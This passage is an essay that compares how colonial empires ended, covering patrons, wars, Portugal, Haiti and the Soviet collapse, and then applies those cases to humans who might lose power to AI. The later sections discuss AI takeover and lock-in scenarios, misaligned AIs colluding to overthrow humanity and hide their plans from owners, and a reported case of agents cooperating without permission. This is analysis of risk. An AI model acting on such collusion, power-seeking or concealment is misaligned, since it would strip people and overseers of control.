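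The American promise of Philippine independence may have been less secure than this suggests. In 1938 Paul McNutt, the American high commissioner in Manila, publicly urged the United States to reconsider it, partly because of the threat from Japan. The Philippines was also unusual in competing with powerful producers in the United States, whereas few British farmers had a reason to want India out of the empire.

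India had no date for independence in 1939, but it had elected provincial governments. The Government of India Act of 1935 put the provinces under ministers responsible to elected assemblies and raised the number of voters about fivefold, to over 30 million. Congress took office in seven of the eleven provinces in 1937. Governors could still overrule their ministers in an emergency, and the viceroy kept control of defence and foreign policy. The act also proposed a federation that would include the Indian princes, but too few of them agreed to join for it to take effect.

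Whether the act was a step towards independence depends on why Britain passed it. According to Hack, Gallagher saw the reforms of 1919 and 1935 as attempts to avoid decolonisation. They drew Indian politicians into provincial affairs and left Britain in charge of the army and the central finances. The plan did not work as intended, because Congress used the elections to build a national following and had more than four million members by 1939. Even without a war, India would probably have become a self-governing dominion within a couple of decades, though Britain might have kept control of defence for longer.

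This is much harder to say of Africa. In December 1938 Malcolm MacDonald, the colonial secretary, told the House of Commons that some colonies might need generations or even centuries to reach self-government. Tanganyika reached it twenty-three years later. If the war and its consequences shortened the wait from a century to about twenty-five years, saying that they settled "only the date" would have meant little to anyone living there.

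The political scientist Lynn Tesser, in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, doubts that mass politics was strong enough to support the argument. She looks at new states between 1770 and 1970 and finds that most people had religious, local or other loyalties rather than national ones, and that many activists wanted autonomy or equal treatment within the empire. The great powers often mistook this unrest for a demand for nationhood and responded by recognising new states. She also argues that empires remained viable even after major wars, so she gives patrons a larger role than either nationalism or exhaustion from war. Her account fits much of French West Africa better than India, where Congress had demanded complete independence since 1929.

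### Ten cases compared

In the table below, the invasions are those of 1939 to 1945, and a patron counts only if it worked against the colonial ruler.

| Territory and year of independence | Did an enemy invade the colony? | Did an enemy invade the metropole? | Did a patron oppose the ruler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1946 | Yes | No | No |
| India, 1947 | Only the north-eastern edge | No | Barely; Roosevelt urged concessions in 1942 |
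| Burma, 1948 | Yes | No | Japan, until 1945 |
| Ceylon, 1948 | No, apart from air raids | No | No |
| Indonesia, 1949 | Yes | Yes | The United States, by 1949 |
| Vietnam, 1954 | Yes | Yes | China, from 1950 |
| Malaya, 1957 | Yes | No | No |
| Ghana, 1957 | No | No | No |
| Algeria, 1962 | Allied landings in 1942 | Yes | Tunisia, Morocco, Egypt and China |
| Angola, 1975 | No | No | The Soviet Union, Cuba and African neighbours |

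The five colonies that Japan overran became independent about seven years earlier, on average, than the other five. That seems to support the importance of war, but the gap shrinks to less than three years if we leave out Angola.

After 1945, independence movements had outside patrons in Indonesia, Vietnam, Algeria and Angola, where the ruler fought the movement that eventually took power. In Ceylon, Malaya and Ghana, Britain negotiated with politicians it could accept, and they had no such patrons. In Malaya, Britain also fought communist guerrillas, who had little help from abroad and lost. Movements probably looked for a patron when the ruler refused to leave, and had less need of one when it was willing to talk, so patrons probably did not cause the longer wars.

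The war affected even Ceylon and Ghana, the best cases for the view that neither invasion nor a patron was necessary. After Japan took Malaya, Britain relied on Ceylon for rubber and for bases in the Indian Ocean, and in 1943 it promised the island's ministers full internal self-government after the war. In the Gold Coast, ex-soldiers and wartime prices played a large part in the unrest of 1948.

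The ten cases also influenced one another. Britain ruled five of them, and losing India and the Indian Army left it with less reason to hold Ceylon and less ability to hold Burma. Algerian nationalists began their war within months of the French defeat in Vietnam. The table therefore provides far fewer than ten independent tests. It also includes only colonies that became independent, so it offers some evidence about when empires ended but very little about whether they had to end.

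### Portugal, the last to leave

Portugal is the hardest case for the view that the Second World War ended the empires. It stayed neutral, and although Japan occupied its half of Timor, no foreign army entered Portugal or its African colonies. It had no war debt on the British scale and no liberation movement at home to set an example. In 1951 its dictator, António Salazar, renamed the colonies "overseas provinces" and insisted that they were part of Portugal.

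Rebellions nevertheless began in Angola in 1961, in Guinea-Bissau in 1963 and in Mozambique in 1964. By the early 1970s Portugal, a poor country of about nine million people, had some 150,000 soldiers in Africa, many of them African, and was spending over two-fifths of its budget on defence. More than 8,000 of its soldiers died. In April 1974 a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in a day. They had first organised over promotions, but many had also concluded that the army could not win in Africa. Within nineteen months Portugal had recognised the independence of all its African colonies.

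Great-power war was therefore not necessary for the empires to end, but it may have made a large difference to when they ended. Belgium, another small country with an enormous African colony, suffered German occupation and left the Congo in 1960, fifteen years before Portugal left Angola. The war cannot explain the whole gap, because Belgium, unlike Portugal, also had elections.

The sociologist David Strang's *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994) explains why democracy at home could matter. As European citizens gained the vote and social rights, the gap between them and colonial subjects grew, and nationalists could demand in the colonies what the metropole's own constitution promised. Leaders in the metropole did not want to extend full citizenship to millions of colonial subjects, but they also found it distasteful to crush movements that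 were asking for Western institutions. A dictatorship would face less of this tension. Spain, like Portugal, was a neutral dictatorship and kept its last African territories until 1975, though it had given up northern Morocco in 1956 and Equatorial Guinea in 1968 without long wars. Because both countries were undemocratic and had been neutral in the Second World War, we cannot tell from them whether dictatorship or neutrality mattered more.

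Portugal's case does not show that an empire would have ended without patrons either. The Soviet Union, China and Cuba armed or trained the rebels, and newly independent neighbours gave them bases that Portugal could raid but not occupy. Thomas notes that events in the Belgian Congo and in British southern Africa strongly affected Angola and Mozambique. In Guinea-Bissau, Soviet anti-aircraft missiles began bringing down Portuguese planes in March 1973, which took away the army's main advantage. But in Angola, three rival movements spent much of their effort fighting one another and posed little threat to the main towns by 1974. Portugal left Angola because its army had given up on the war as a whole. Foreign powers then had the most influence over who would govern the country, as Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped one movement defeat rivals backed by South Africa, Zaire and the United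 States.

### What the statistical studies found

Several scholars have tried to improve on such comparisons by studying every colony for which they could find records. They use event history analysis, a method doctors also use to study patients' survival. For each year, they take the territories that are still dependent and look for what distinguishes those that become independent that year from the rest.

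Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, applied this method to the Western overseas empires. He found that old colonies became independent at virtually the same rate as young ones, whereas the rate should have risen with age if colonies left when they had matured politically. The rate depended on the historical period, and colonies of very different ages left in the same waves. Strang concluded that the main causes were external to the colony, and pointed to the dominance of one world power, the growth of anti-colonial opinion, and the spread of independence from one colony to another.

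This counts against the idea that each colony was slowly becoming ready for independence. But "external" covers more than war and patrons. A change of mind in London was external to Nigeria, and so was the example of Ghana. The study shows that colonies became independent around the same time, which several of the rival explanations would predict.

Wimmer and Feinstein's *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, a larger study, estimates the effect of war itself. It follows 145 of today's countries until each became a nation-state, with a constitution in the name of an equal citizenry and control of its own foreign policy. The main model covers 16,488 country-years, counting each country once for every year it could still become a nation-state. The model estimates a coefficient *b* for each cause, and one more unit of that cause multiplies the odds of becoming a nation-state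 in the following year by *e* to the power *b*.

A war elsewhere in the empire multiplies the odds of independence by about 1.35 (a coefficient of 0.297), and a war in the territory itself by about 1.62 (0.481). Having a national organisation of any kind nearly triples them (1.087). For a colony with a 2 per cent chance of independence in an ordinary year, one war elsewhere in the empire raises that chance to 2.7 per cent, one war on its own soil to 3.2 per cent, and a national organisation to 5.7 per cent. Independence also spread between neighbours, as each nation-state that had appeared in the neighbourhood within five years multiplied the odds by about 1.67.

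Wimmer and Feinstein estimate that a dependent territory's odds of independence fell by nearly 5 per cent for each extra percentage point of the world's military and economic power that its imperial centre held. If the centre's share fell by ten points, the odds would rise by about 60 per cent. But this result disappears when they compare each territory only with itself over time, while the effects of war become larger.

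On this evidence, war helped, but political organisation mattered at least as much. Wimmer and Feinstein found no reliable effect of literacy or of railways, their measure of industrial development, which counts against the view that modernisation would have ended the empires anyway. A working paper by Papanikos (2026) finds the opposite, that development explains the growth in the number of states, and also finds a separate jump after 1960. But many other things rose along with development and the number of states over those two centuries, so the shared trend is weaker evidence than a comparison of individual territories.

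Wimmer and Feinstein's study is limited on this question because it counts the Second World War and a colonial rebellion as one war each, and does not measure help from patrons. The wars they cite as weakening an empire include the Mau Mau rising in Kenya and the Malayan insurgency, which they say helped speed up Ghana's independence. Colonial subjects fought those campaigns, so part of the effect of "war" is an effect of resistance elsewhere. The underlying chance of independence also rose sharply after 1945 for reasons the model cannot identify. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest American power, the United Nations, world economic growth and declining support for empire at home as possible causes. Any lasting damage from the Second World War would also be hidden in that rise.

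They disagree with Strang on two points that bear on patrons and on Portugal. They found no reliable effect of having one dominant world power, and no sign that the colonies of democracies became independent sooner than others. They did confirm that independence spread within empires.

The political scientist Bridget Coggins gives outside states a much larger role. Earlier models had looked only at conditions inside the territory, so for *Friends in High Places* (2011) she collected data on independence movements and on recognition by the great powers between 1931 and 2000. In *How Do States Respond to Secession?* (2017) she reports that about two-thirds of the movements that demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually achieved it. Some won outright on the battlefield, but most combined violence at home with persuasion abroad. When the strongest states agreed about a movement,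 their position decided the outcome, and local politics decided it only when they disagreed. Those states usually acted on their own interests, and a government facing separatists at home was unlikely to support separatists elsewhere.

Recognition comes late in the process, though. In most successful cases the old ruler had already consented, so foreign governments had little reason to object. The United States recognised Ghana in 1957 on the day it became independent, but that does not explain why Britain left. Coggins's findings are more useful for contested cases, where a movement controls territory that the former ruler still claims.

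### America, Haiti and the Spanish colonies

The first European empires in the Americas broke up between 1775 and 1825, long before the United Nations or the Cold War. The United States clearly benefited from a patron, France, which secretly sent gunpowder and muskets before it joined the war openly in 1778. In September 1781 a French fleet drove off the British ships trying to reach Lord Cornwallis's army at Yorktown, Virginia, and almost as many French soldiers as American ones then besieged him. His surrender persuaded Parliament to stop fighting. The rebels might have outlasted Britain on their own, because the country was too large to occupy, but they could hardly have trapped an army on the coast without a navy.

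Canada's history suggests that colonies might have become independent without war or outside patrons. Canada stayed in the empire, gained control of its internal affairs from the 1840s and had full legislative independence by 1931, with no war against Britain. But its political leaders were mostly white settlers, and British ministers granted them concessions that Indians were refused for another century. Those ministers had also learned from losing the thirteen colonies in war.

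In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, great-power war had a more complicated effect. About half a million enslaved people lived there when a huge uprising began in August 1791. France went to war with Britain and Spain in 1793. Spain armed some of the rebels, including Toussaint Louverture, and Britain invaded. French officials, desperate for soldiers, declared the slaves free that summer, and the government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies in February 1794. Louverture then joined the French side and became the colony's ruler over the next few years.

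Peace almost reversed all this. Once Britain stopped fighting France in October 1801, Napoleon could send a large army across the Atlantic, and it captured Louverture in June 1802. Black soldiers and cultivators rebelled again when they learned that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. By the end of the year, yellow fever and the fighting had killed most of the French troops, including their commander. War with Britain resumed in May 1803, and a British blockade cut off supplies and reinforcements. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804. The blockade hastened the French defeat, but the Haitians and yellow fever had already destroyed most of the army while Europe was at peace.

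Haiti had no reliable patron afterwards. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs for recognition, mainly to compensate former slave owners, and Haiti borrowed from French banks to begin paying. The United States, where slavery was still legal, withheld recognition until 1862.

Spain's colonies had rebelled before Napoleon weakened Spain. In 1780 Túpac Amaru II led a large uprising in the Andes, which Spain crushed within about three years. Perhaps 100,000 people died. Local councils in Caracas and Buenos Aires seized power two years after Napoleon removed the king in 1808, at first in the king's name. Wimmer and Feinstein add that Spain had already lost much of its fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, which made it harder to fight movements overseas.

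The opportunity ended in 1814, when King Ferdinand VII returned to Madrid. The next year he sent about 10,000 soldiers to South America, and by the end of 1816 they and local royalists had recovered almost everything except the region around Buenos Aires. Independence armies then won most of the continent while Europe was at peace. José de San Martín crossed the Andes into Chile in 1817, and Simón Bolívar took Bogotá in 1819. In January 1820 troops waiting at Cádiz to sail for America mutinied instead, much as Portuguese officers would turn against their government in 1974. British volunteers and loans helped Bolívar, and the British navy discouraged other European powers from intervening for Spain.

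Napoleon's invasion gave the rebels time to organise, but Spain's recovery in 1816 suggests that time alone was not enough. Cuba and Puerto Rico stayed Spanish until 1898. Cubans fought for independence from 1868 to 1878 and again from 1895, and Spain left after the United States entered the war. The United States then occupied Cuba and kept Puerto Rico.

### The Soviet Union in 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union is better evidence that an empire can end without either cause. The Soviet Union had taken over most of the Russian Empire's subject peoples, from Estonians to Uzbeks, and governed them through fifteen republics with their own borders and institutions. It lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan by 1989 and spent heavily on competing with the United States, but no great power attacked it. According to Wimmer and Feinstein, it still had an extraordinary share of the world's military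 and economic power when it broke up, and their model would have predicted that it could survive.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections to revive the system. Nationalists in the Baltic republics used both, and Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, but Gorbachev did not go on to use force on the scale needed to hold the union together. In August hardliners tried to overthrow him and failed within three days, partly because Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, rallied crowds in Moscow against them. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union.

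The United States, the most powerful potential patron, had argued against the breakup of the Soviet Union. It had never recognised the annexation of the Baltic states, but on 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kiev and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". His government feared civil war and the loss of control over nuclear weapons. The republics won because their rulers had split. Yeltsin wanted to govern Russia without Gorbachev above him, so the largest nation in the empire stopped defending it.

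Wimmer and Feinstein wonder whether the same unwillingness explains much of Africa's independence around 1960, which their model also predicts poorly. They also suggest that the Kremlin may already have been too weak at home to use its forces, and that their yearly figures may be too coarse to show this. The weakness was internal in either case, but that doesn't show that other empires would have ended in the same way. Gorbachev faced republics with their own parliaments and presidents, and few colonial subjects had such institutions before 1945.

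### Peoples who never regained self-rule

Whether a territory gained recognised independence in 1991 depended on whether it was a republic of the union. Chechnya also declared independence that year, but it was a territory within Russia rather than a union republic, and no major government recognised it. Russia invaded in 1994, withdrew in 1996 after a failed campaign with heavy losses, and returned in 1999 to reconquer it. Coggins finds that recognition is more likely when a territory is already an organised unit with its own borders. But she notes that other states have most recently applied this principle when an entire country dissolved into its constituent parts, as the Soviet Union did. Chechnya had an internal border too, but Russia did not break up.

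Such peoples are easy to miss in the statistics. Wimmer and Feinstein's territories are the countries that existed in 2001, and 139 of the 145 had become nation-states by then. The other six were absolute monarchies, so the data include no people still under foreign rule. Wimmer and Feinstein acknowledge that Kurdistan, Tibet, Western Sahara and southern Sudan are missing, but argue that this matters little because few territories break away from modern nation-states. They also got similar results when they added the provinces of federal states. But because nearly every territory in the study succeeded, its data can be used to estimate what made success come sooner, not how likely a subject people is to succeed. Coggins includes failures, which is why her figure is two-thirds, but even she leaves out peoples whose rulers prevented them from making a demand at all.

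Today's independence movements have worse prospects than earlier ones, and in *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century*, Coggins expects most of them to fail. The successful movements in her study include many from colonies, whose status gave them a claim to independence that other states were willing to accept. Few territories now have that status.

Several of the failures had patrons. The Treaty of Sèvres in 1920 offered the Kurds a possible state, but the victors dropped the idea three years later, after Turkey recovered militarily. In the early 1970s Iran and the United States armed a Kurdish rebellion in Iraq to pressure Baghdad. When Iran settled its border dispute with Iraq in March 1975, it cut off the supplies, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. Iraqi Kurds gained real autonomy after the Gulf War of 1991, when American and allied aircraft kept the Iraqi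 army away. In a 2017 referendum that the United States opposed, more than 90 per cent of voters chose independence, and Iraqi forces then took back the oil city of Kirkuk.

Tibet governed itself for almost four decades after China's last dynasty fell, then lost its independence to the new communist government in 1950 and 1951. The CIA trained and armed Tibetan guerrillas from the late 1950s, partly at a base in Nepal, but ended its support around the time the United States began to seek better relations with China. No patron was likely to give more help, because China had a large army nearby and, from 1964, nuclear weapons.

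So many Americans settled in Hawaii that independence would no longer have restored the old society. American planters and businessmen, supported by marines from an American warship, overthrew the Hawaiian queen in 1893. The United States annexed the islands in 1898, during its war with Spain, when it wanted a naval base on the way to the Philippines. By the time Hawaii voted to become an American state in 1959, native Hawaiians were a minority of its voters.

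## Would humans ruled by AI have an outside power to turn to?

Tibetans and Kurds lost their patrons, but they lived in a world of several strong states and could at least look for others. Even at the height of its empire, Britain had independent rivals. Humans who had lost power to AI systems might have no comparable outside power to ask for help. That would depend on how many independent powers were left, and researchers disagree about the likely number.

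Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several ways of losing power. People are dominated if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, and incapacitated if they can no longer secure food, shelter or a decent life. Humanity is disenfranchised if it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Colonial subjects were dominated and had little say in their own government, but humanity as a whole was never disenfranchised, because the rulers were human too, as were the patrons who eventually helped some of the colonised. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme amounts of power, which he regards as speculative.

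### A ruler with no neighbours

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that a ruler could last without outside interference. It examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so its argument does not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

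They list foreign intervention first among the things that have brought governments down. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their native allies after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a government without invading. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A highly unified world, such as one with a world government, would have no foreigners to do any of this.

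AGI might also remove some internal causes of change. Human leaders die and their successors think differently, but an AI system need not age. Portugal lost its African empire after its own officers rebelled, and a mutiny at Cádiz kept Spanish reinforcements from reaching South America. A ruler whose soldiers were AI systems that shared its goals would not have to worry about such revolts.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then imagine a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems and wants to stay in control. Its AI systems could do all the work it needed, so people could not harm it by striking or refusing to cooperate. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an AI system to watch each person.

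Such surveillance would have been very expensive when they wrote. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight specialised chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, so one watcher running around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so after ten years the same watcher might cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. They expect a world with AGI to be rich enough to afford this, and they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to prevent an outside power from forming, by stopping anyone from gathering enough weapons or wealth to rival it or from settling parts of space beyond its control.

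Their main exception is that an alien civilisation could be at least as strong as the institution when the two first met. The best models they know of put such a meeting billions of years away, so aliens are unlikely patrons. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack of a very centralised system might do worldwide damage.

Most of this is plausible once one institution dominates the world, but they argue that it is feasible and say little about how likely it is. Their institution also needs AI systems that reliably share its goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. They warn that if people keep building more capable AI without solving this problem, systems whose goals differ from what people intended could end up ruling permanently. But such a ruler would also need loyal subordinates and successors. If it could not make them, it might split as the Soviet leadership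 did in 1991, and each part would then be an outside power to the others.

### Losing power in every country at once

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power globally and permanently without a single ruler or any coordinated attempt to seize control. It argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people in order to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has reason to educate them and take some notice of what they want, but it would have much less reason if it got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits.

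Workers' pay equals about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose most of their wages and with them their influence as customers. Companies that kept people in charge would tend to lose business to those that did not. The winners could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

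Colonial rulers always depended on their subjects. Britain could not have governed India without Indian clerks, taxpayers and soldiers, and cocoa farmers in the Gold Coast could hurt European firms by refusing to sell. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which such refusals no longer matter. People in that world might also have no human outside power to turn to, because all of the roughly two hundred governments would be under the same pressure to replace people with AI.

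One of the milder outcomes of AI rule has been compared to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence within the states that surround them. Under this outcome, humans might live comfortably while AI systems made most of the important decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues explain well why such a loss would reinforce itself, but their case that it would be permanent is weaker. They expect competition to displace anyone who resists. That is more convincing for companies, which go bankrupt, than for states, very few of which have disappeared through conquest since 1945. A country that kept people in charge might become relatively poor and still survive. It could give refuge to people from elsewhere, though it might be too weak to do much more.

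### Barnett's case for many powers

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks it unlikely that one AI system, or a united group of them, will violently take over the world, especially while humans are still in charge. He starts with similar cases, namely how wealth is distributed among people, power among nations and revenue among businesses. All three distributions are very unequal, but a single holder rarely has more than 80 per cent of the total. He therefore thinks that, before looking at the details, we should give a low probability to one AI system gaining that much power.

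Such distributions are usually far from domination by one state. For example, if there were 200 states, and the second had half the power of the first, the third had a third of it, and so on, the first would hold only about 17 per cent of the total.

But the result depends on which class one chooses. Many businesses share the world's revenue, but one company can have most of a particular market, as Google does in web search. Many nations share power over the world, but one government usually has nearly all the organised force within a territory, as Belgium did in the Congo. Among species, humans have almost all the power. Barnett's classes fit best if many developers build AI systems that improve at similar rates and have to trade with one another, and fit badly if one system can improve itself much faster than the others.

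Barnett also doubts that AI systems would combine against humans, because different companies train different systems, and even copies of one system might each want things for themselves. He expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. Critics have answered that AI systems could take over human institutions without being united, just as Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. Another reply is that the change might be sudden, because AI systems that gained an advantage over humans might expect to lose it soon and so use it quickly.

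Barnett puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent, though he thinks it more likely in the very long run. He expects AI systems to inherit human laws and to find trade more profitable than war, so people would keep legal rights and a good deal of property even if they became relatively powerless. He therefore does not accept the comparison with colonial conquest, in which the two sides usually had separate legal systems and little shared history.

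If he is right about the laws, humans might not need rescuing, but his reference classes do not show that they could find a rescuer if they did. In 1914 no empire had close to 80 per cent of the world's power, yet Africans could get little help from one European state against another because most of the strong ones had African colonies. In 1919 the victors shared out German and Ottoman territory with little regard for the inhabitants. A world of many powers gives subject peoples a chance of finding a patron only if at least one power has a reason to help them.

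### How far ahead could one power get?

Barnett's view is partly compatible with that of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, since he is predicting how power will be distributed and they are asking what a dominant power could do. Their practical conclusions differ because they leave open how far ahead one country or AI system might get. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that much of the discussion of AI and national security rests on what it calls "AI monotheism", the assumption that whoever first builds AGI could keep its advantage for ever, or that the first AGI will be misaligned and kill everyone.

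The research organisation Forethought has published a more exact treatment by Tom Davidson. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economic growth alone and leaves aside the possibility that other countries might attack the leader. If all economies grow by the same percentage each year, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. He represents the result with this equation:

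*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *t* is the time since then. The growth rate is a constant, *k*, times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.01 a year and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. After 40 years their sizes are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger is six times the size of the smaller. After 49 years it is about fifty times the size. The equation shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming, though it cannot hold forever, since it makes the larger economy infinite in year 50.

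But the other countries could trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. The leader would then need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson estimates that its share would rise to about 70 per cent if it gained from AI as Britain did from the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

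Davidson is least sure that the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German factories might then build the new robots, following instructions from American AI. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

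A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying under the title *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects leaks and spying to decline sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and a company staffed entirely by AI would have no jobs for human spies. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. That is a large condition, since other governments would have strong reasons to do both if they saw what was happening in time.

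The philosopher William MacAskill is more confident than Davidson that one side will pull ahead. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, because very rapid AI progress could soon turn a small lead into a decisive one. The leader could then secure its position in stages rather than all at once. A government that was safe for ten years could use that time to make itself safe for the next twenty, and then for forty.

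So far, no AI developer has stayed ahead for long, which fits Davidson's point about copying and gives some support to Barnett. However, AI systems have not yet been able to do AI research without people. MacAskill and the LessWrong commenter expect a lead to start growing quickly once they can. Chips, factories and armies are also advantages, and they may be spread much less evenly than model quality.

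### Would separate powers stay separate?

AI systems built by rival developers may not be independent of one another, because the companies train their models on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods. If a shared method produced misaligned goals, several companies might build systems with the same fault. Bales suggests that cooperation among AI systems would depend partly on whether they had better ways of making agreements with one another than with humans, and on whether humans had anything to offer them.

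Even in a world of many powers, humans could also be left without a patron if those powers permanently agreed to leave each other's subjects alone. MacAskill describes a treaty that two countries could make binding by designing all their military and police AI to obey it. Such a treaty might last indefinitely, but each country would need to inspect the other's systems closely enough to confirm that they would obey it, which nobody can do yet. The victors of 1919 had no comparable way to bind their successors. They accepted one another's mandates, but in 1945 Churchill ordered French troops in Syria to cease fire. If he had been unable to break an earlier promise to France, the Syrians might have waited longer for independence.

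### Which colonial cases come closest

If some states remained under human control, people under AI rule elsewhere might have sympathetic neighbours, as the Algerians had in Tunisia and Morocco. A human-run state could shelter exiles, let them organise and recognise their government in exile. But France needed foreign credit and the goodwill of its allies, and an AI-run state might need neither.

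An AI-run state might still depend on other countries for a time. Davidson points out that no country can currently make advanced chips by itself without a severe loss of output. Human governments might therefore be able to cut off the state's supplies, much as the United States threatened to cut off Dutch aid in 1949, but they would have to act before it built its own factories and mines. After that, the closest case might be Hungary in 1956, when foreign governments sympathised but had no safe way to help. MacAskill thinks future technology might make territory much easier to defend than to conquer. That would protect a human-run state, but would also make it harder for it to free anyone else.

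If several AI powers divided the world between them, humans might hope to use their rivalry as Egypt used the Cold War, but they might lack Egypt's advantages. Egypt had assets that both superpowers wanted, and both superpowers claimed to oppose colonialism. Humans without a state might have nothing similar to offer, and perhaps no AI power would object to ruling them. Their position could then be closer to that of Africans in 1914 than to Egypt's. Bales mentions a better possibility, in which some AI systems care about human flourishing and set up safeguards against those that do not.

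No colonial empire ever ruled the whole world, so colonial history has no real parallel for a single AI power that did. Tibet is perhaps the nearest, since no foreign state would challenge China on its behalf, but many Tibetans could still escape to India, while people under a single AI power would have nowhere to go. Its rule could end only from within, as the Soviet Union's did, and its supporters might be much harder to divide than Soviet officials were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could regularly return its AI systems to earlier, tested versions and put important decisions to a majority vote of many copies. They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate unwanted changes in the institution's goals, though they say they cannot rule out every source of change.

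If the methods failed and the ruler split, outside powers would exist again, but humans would need an organisation able to approach them. The Viet Minh had spent four years preparing for such a chance when Japanese rule in Vietnam collapsed in August 1945. A population under constant surveillance might not be able to prepare at all.

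## Would a rival AI take the humans' side, and at what price?

If several AI powers existed, humans who had lost control could look for a patron among them, but each AI might have more to gain from a deal with the others. People who study AI risk argued about this on the LessWrong forum, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The post reproduces a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. In the scenario's darker ending, misaligned American and Chinese AI systems cooperate, take over the world and kill nearly everyone. Buterin thought such a takeover would be much harder if many separate parties had good defences.

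The safest patron would be an AI that already wanted what people want. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said Buterin's view should make people happier about a world in which only one company builds such an AI. Even if that company were six months behind its rivals, he reasoned, a takeover would need factories and other physical infrastructure that take years to build. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long, because a more advanced AI could sabotage the defences or think of an attack nobody had foreseen. He also expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

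### Collusion and defection

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, considered the case in which every AI is misaligned. He thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. In that case, an army would gain little protection by buying its AI systems from several companies, since all the systems might join the plot.

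Davidson asked why AI factions would collude with one another rather than with some group of humans. Humans can make their offers openly, and a single faction that accepted could expose all the others. Suppose ten factions each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60 per cent. But factions with similar training might decide alike, and then the chance could be close to 95 per cent.

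Finnveden favoured making offers to AIs but did not think this would reliably prevent a takeover if they were far smarter than people, widely used and eager for resources. The AIs would probably find some way to communicate with one another. Davidson answered that humans can communicate with AIs too, so this would not make other AIs better partners than humans. Humans could also back their promises with legal institutions that they were committed to upholding. AIs seeking to seize power would be planning to lie and break the law, so they would have less reason to believe one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after destroying the rule of law.

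Finnveden expected the AIs to try to arrange things so that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. He said he would think a joint takeover less likely if this proved very difficult. The victors of 1919 had such bargaining power because most of them already had troops in the territories they were claiming. AIs might have it too if each controlled its own weapons and factories, but it would be harder to secure for AIs still running on their owners' computers.

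The AIs would also have to hide their collusion from their owners. If AIs from rival companies wrote to each other by email, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Any method that let one AI check another's intentions might help humans check them too. These are good reasons to doubt that collusion would be easy, but they would be much weaker if the AIs were far more capable than the people and tools watching them.

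METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated and cooperated without permission. Those agents came from one developer, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether rival developers' systems would trust one another.

### How much would humans have to offer?

LessWrong user GideonF suggested that one misaligned AI might help humanity defeat two others in return for 80 per cent of everything a civilisation from Earth could ever reach in space. If it joined the others instead, it would get about a third.

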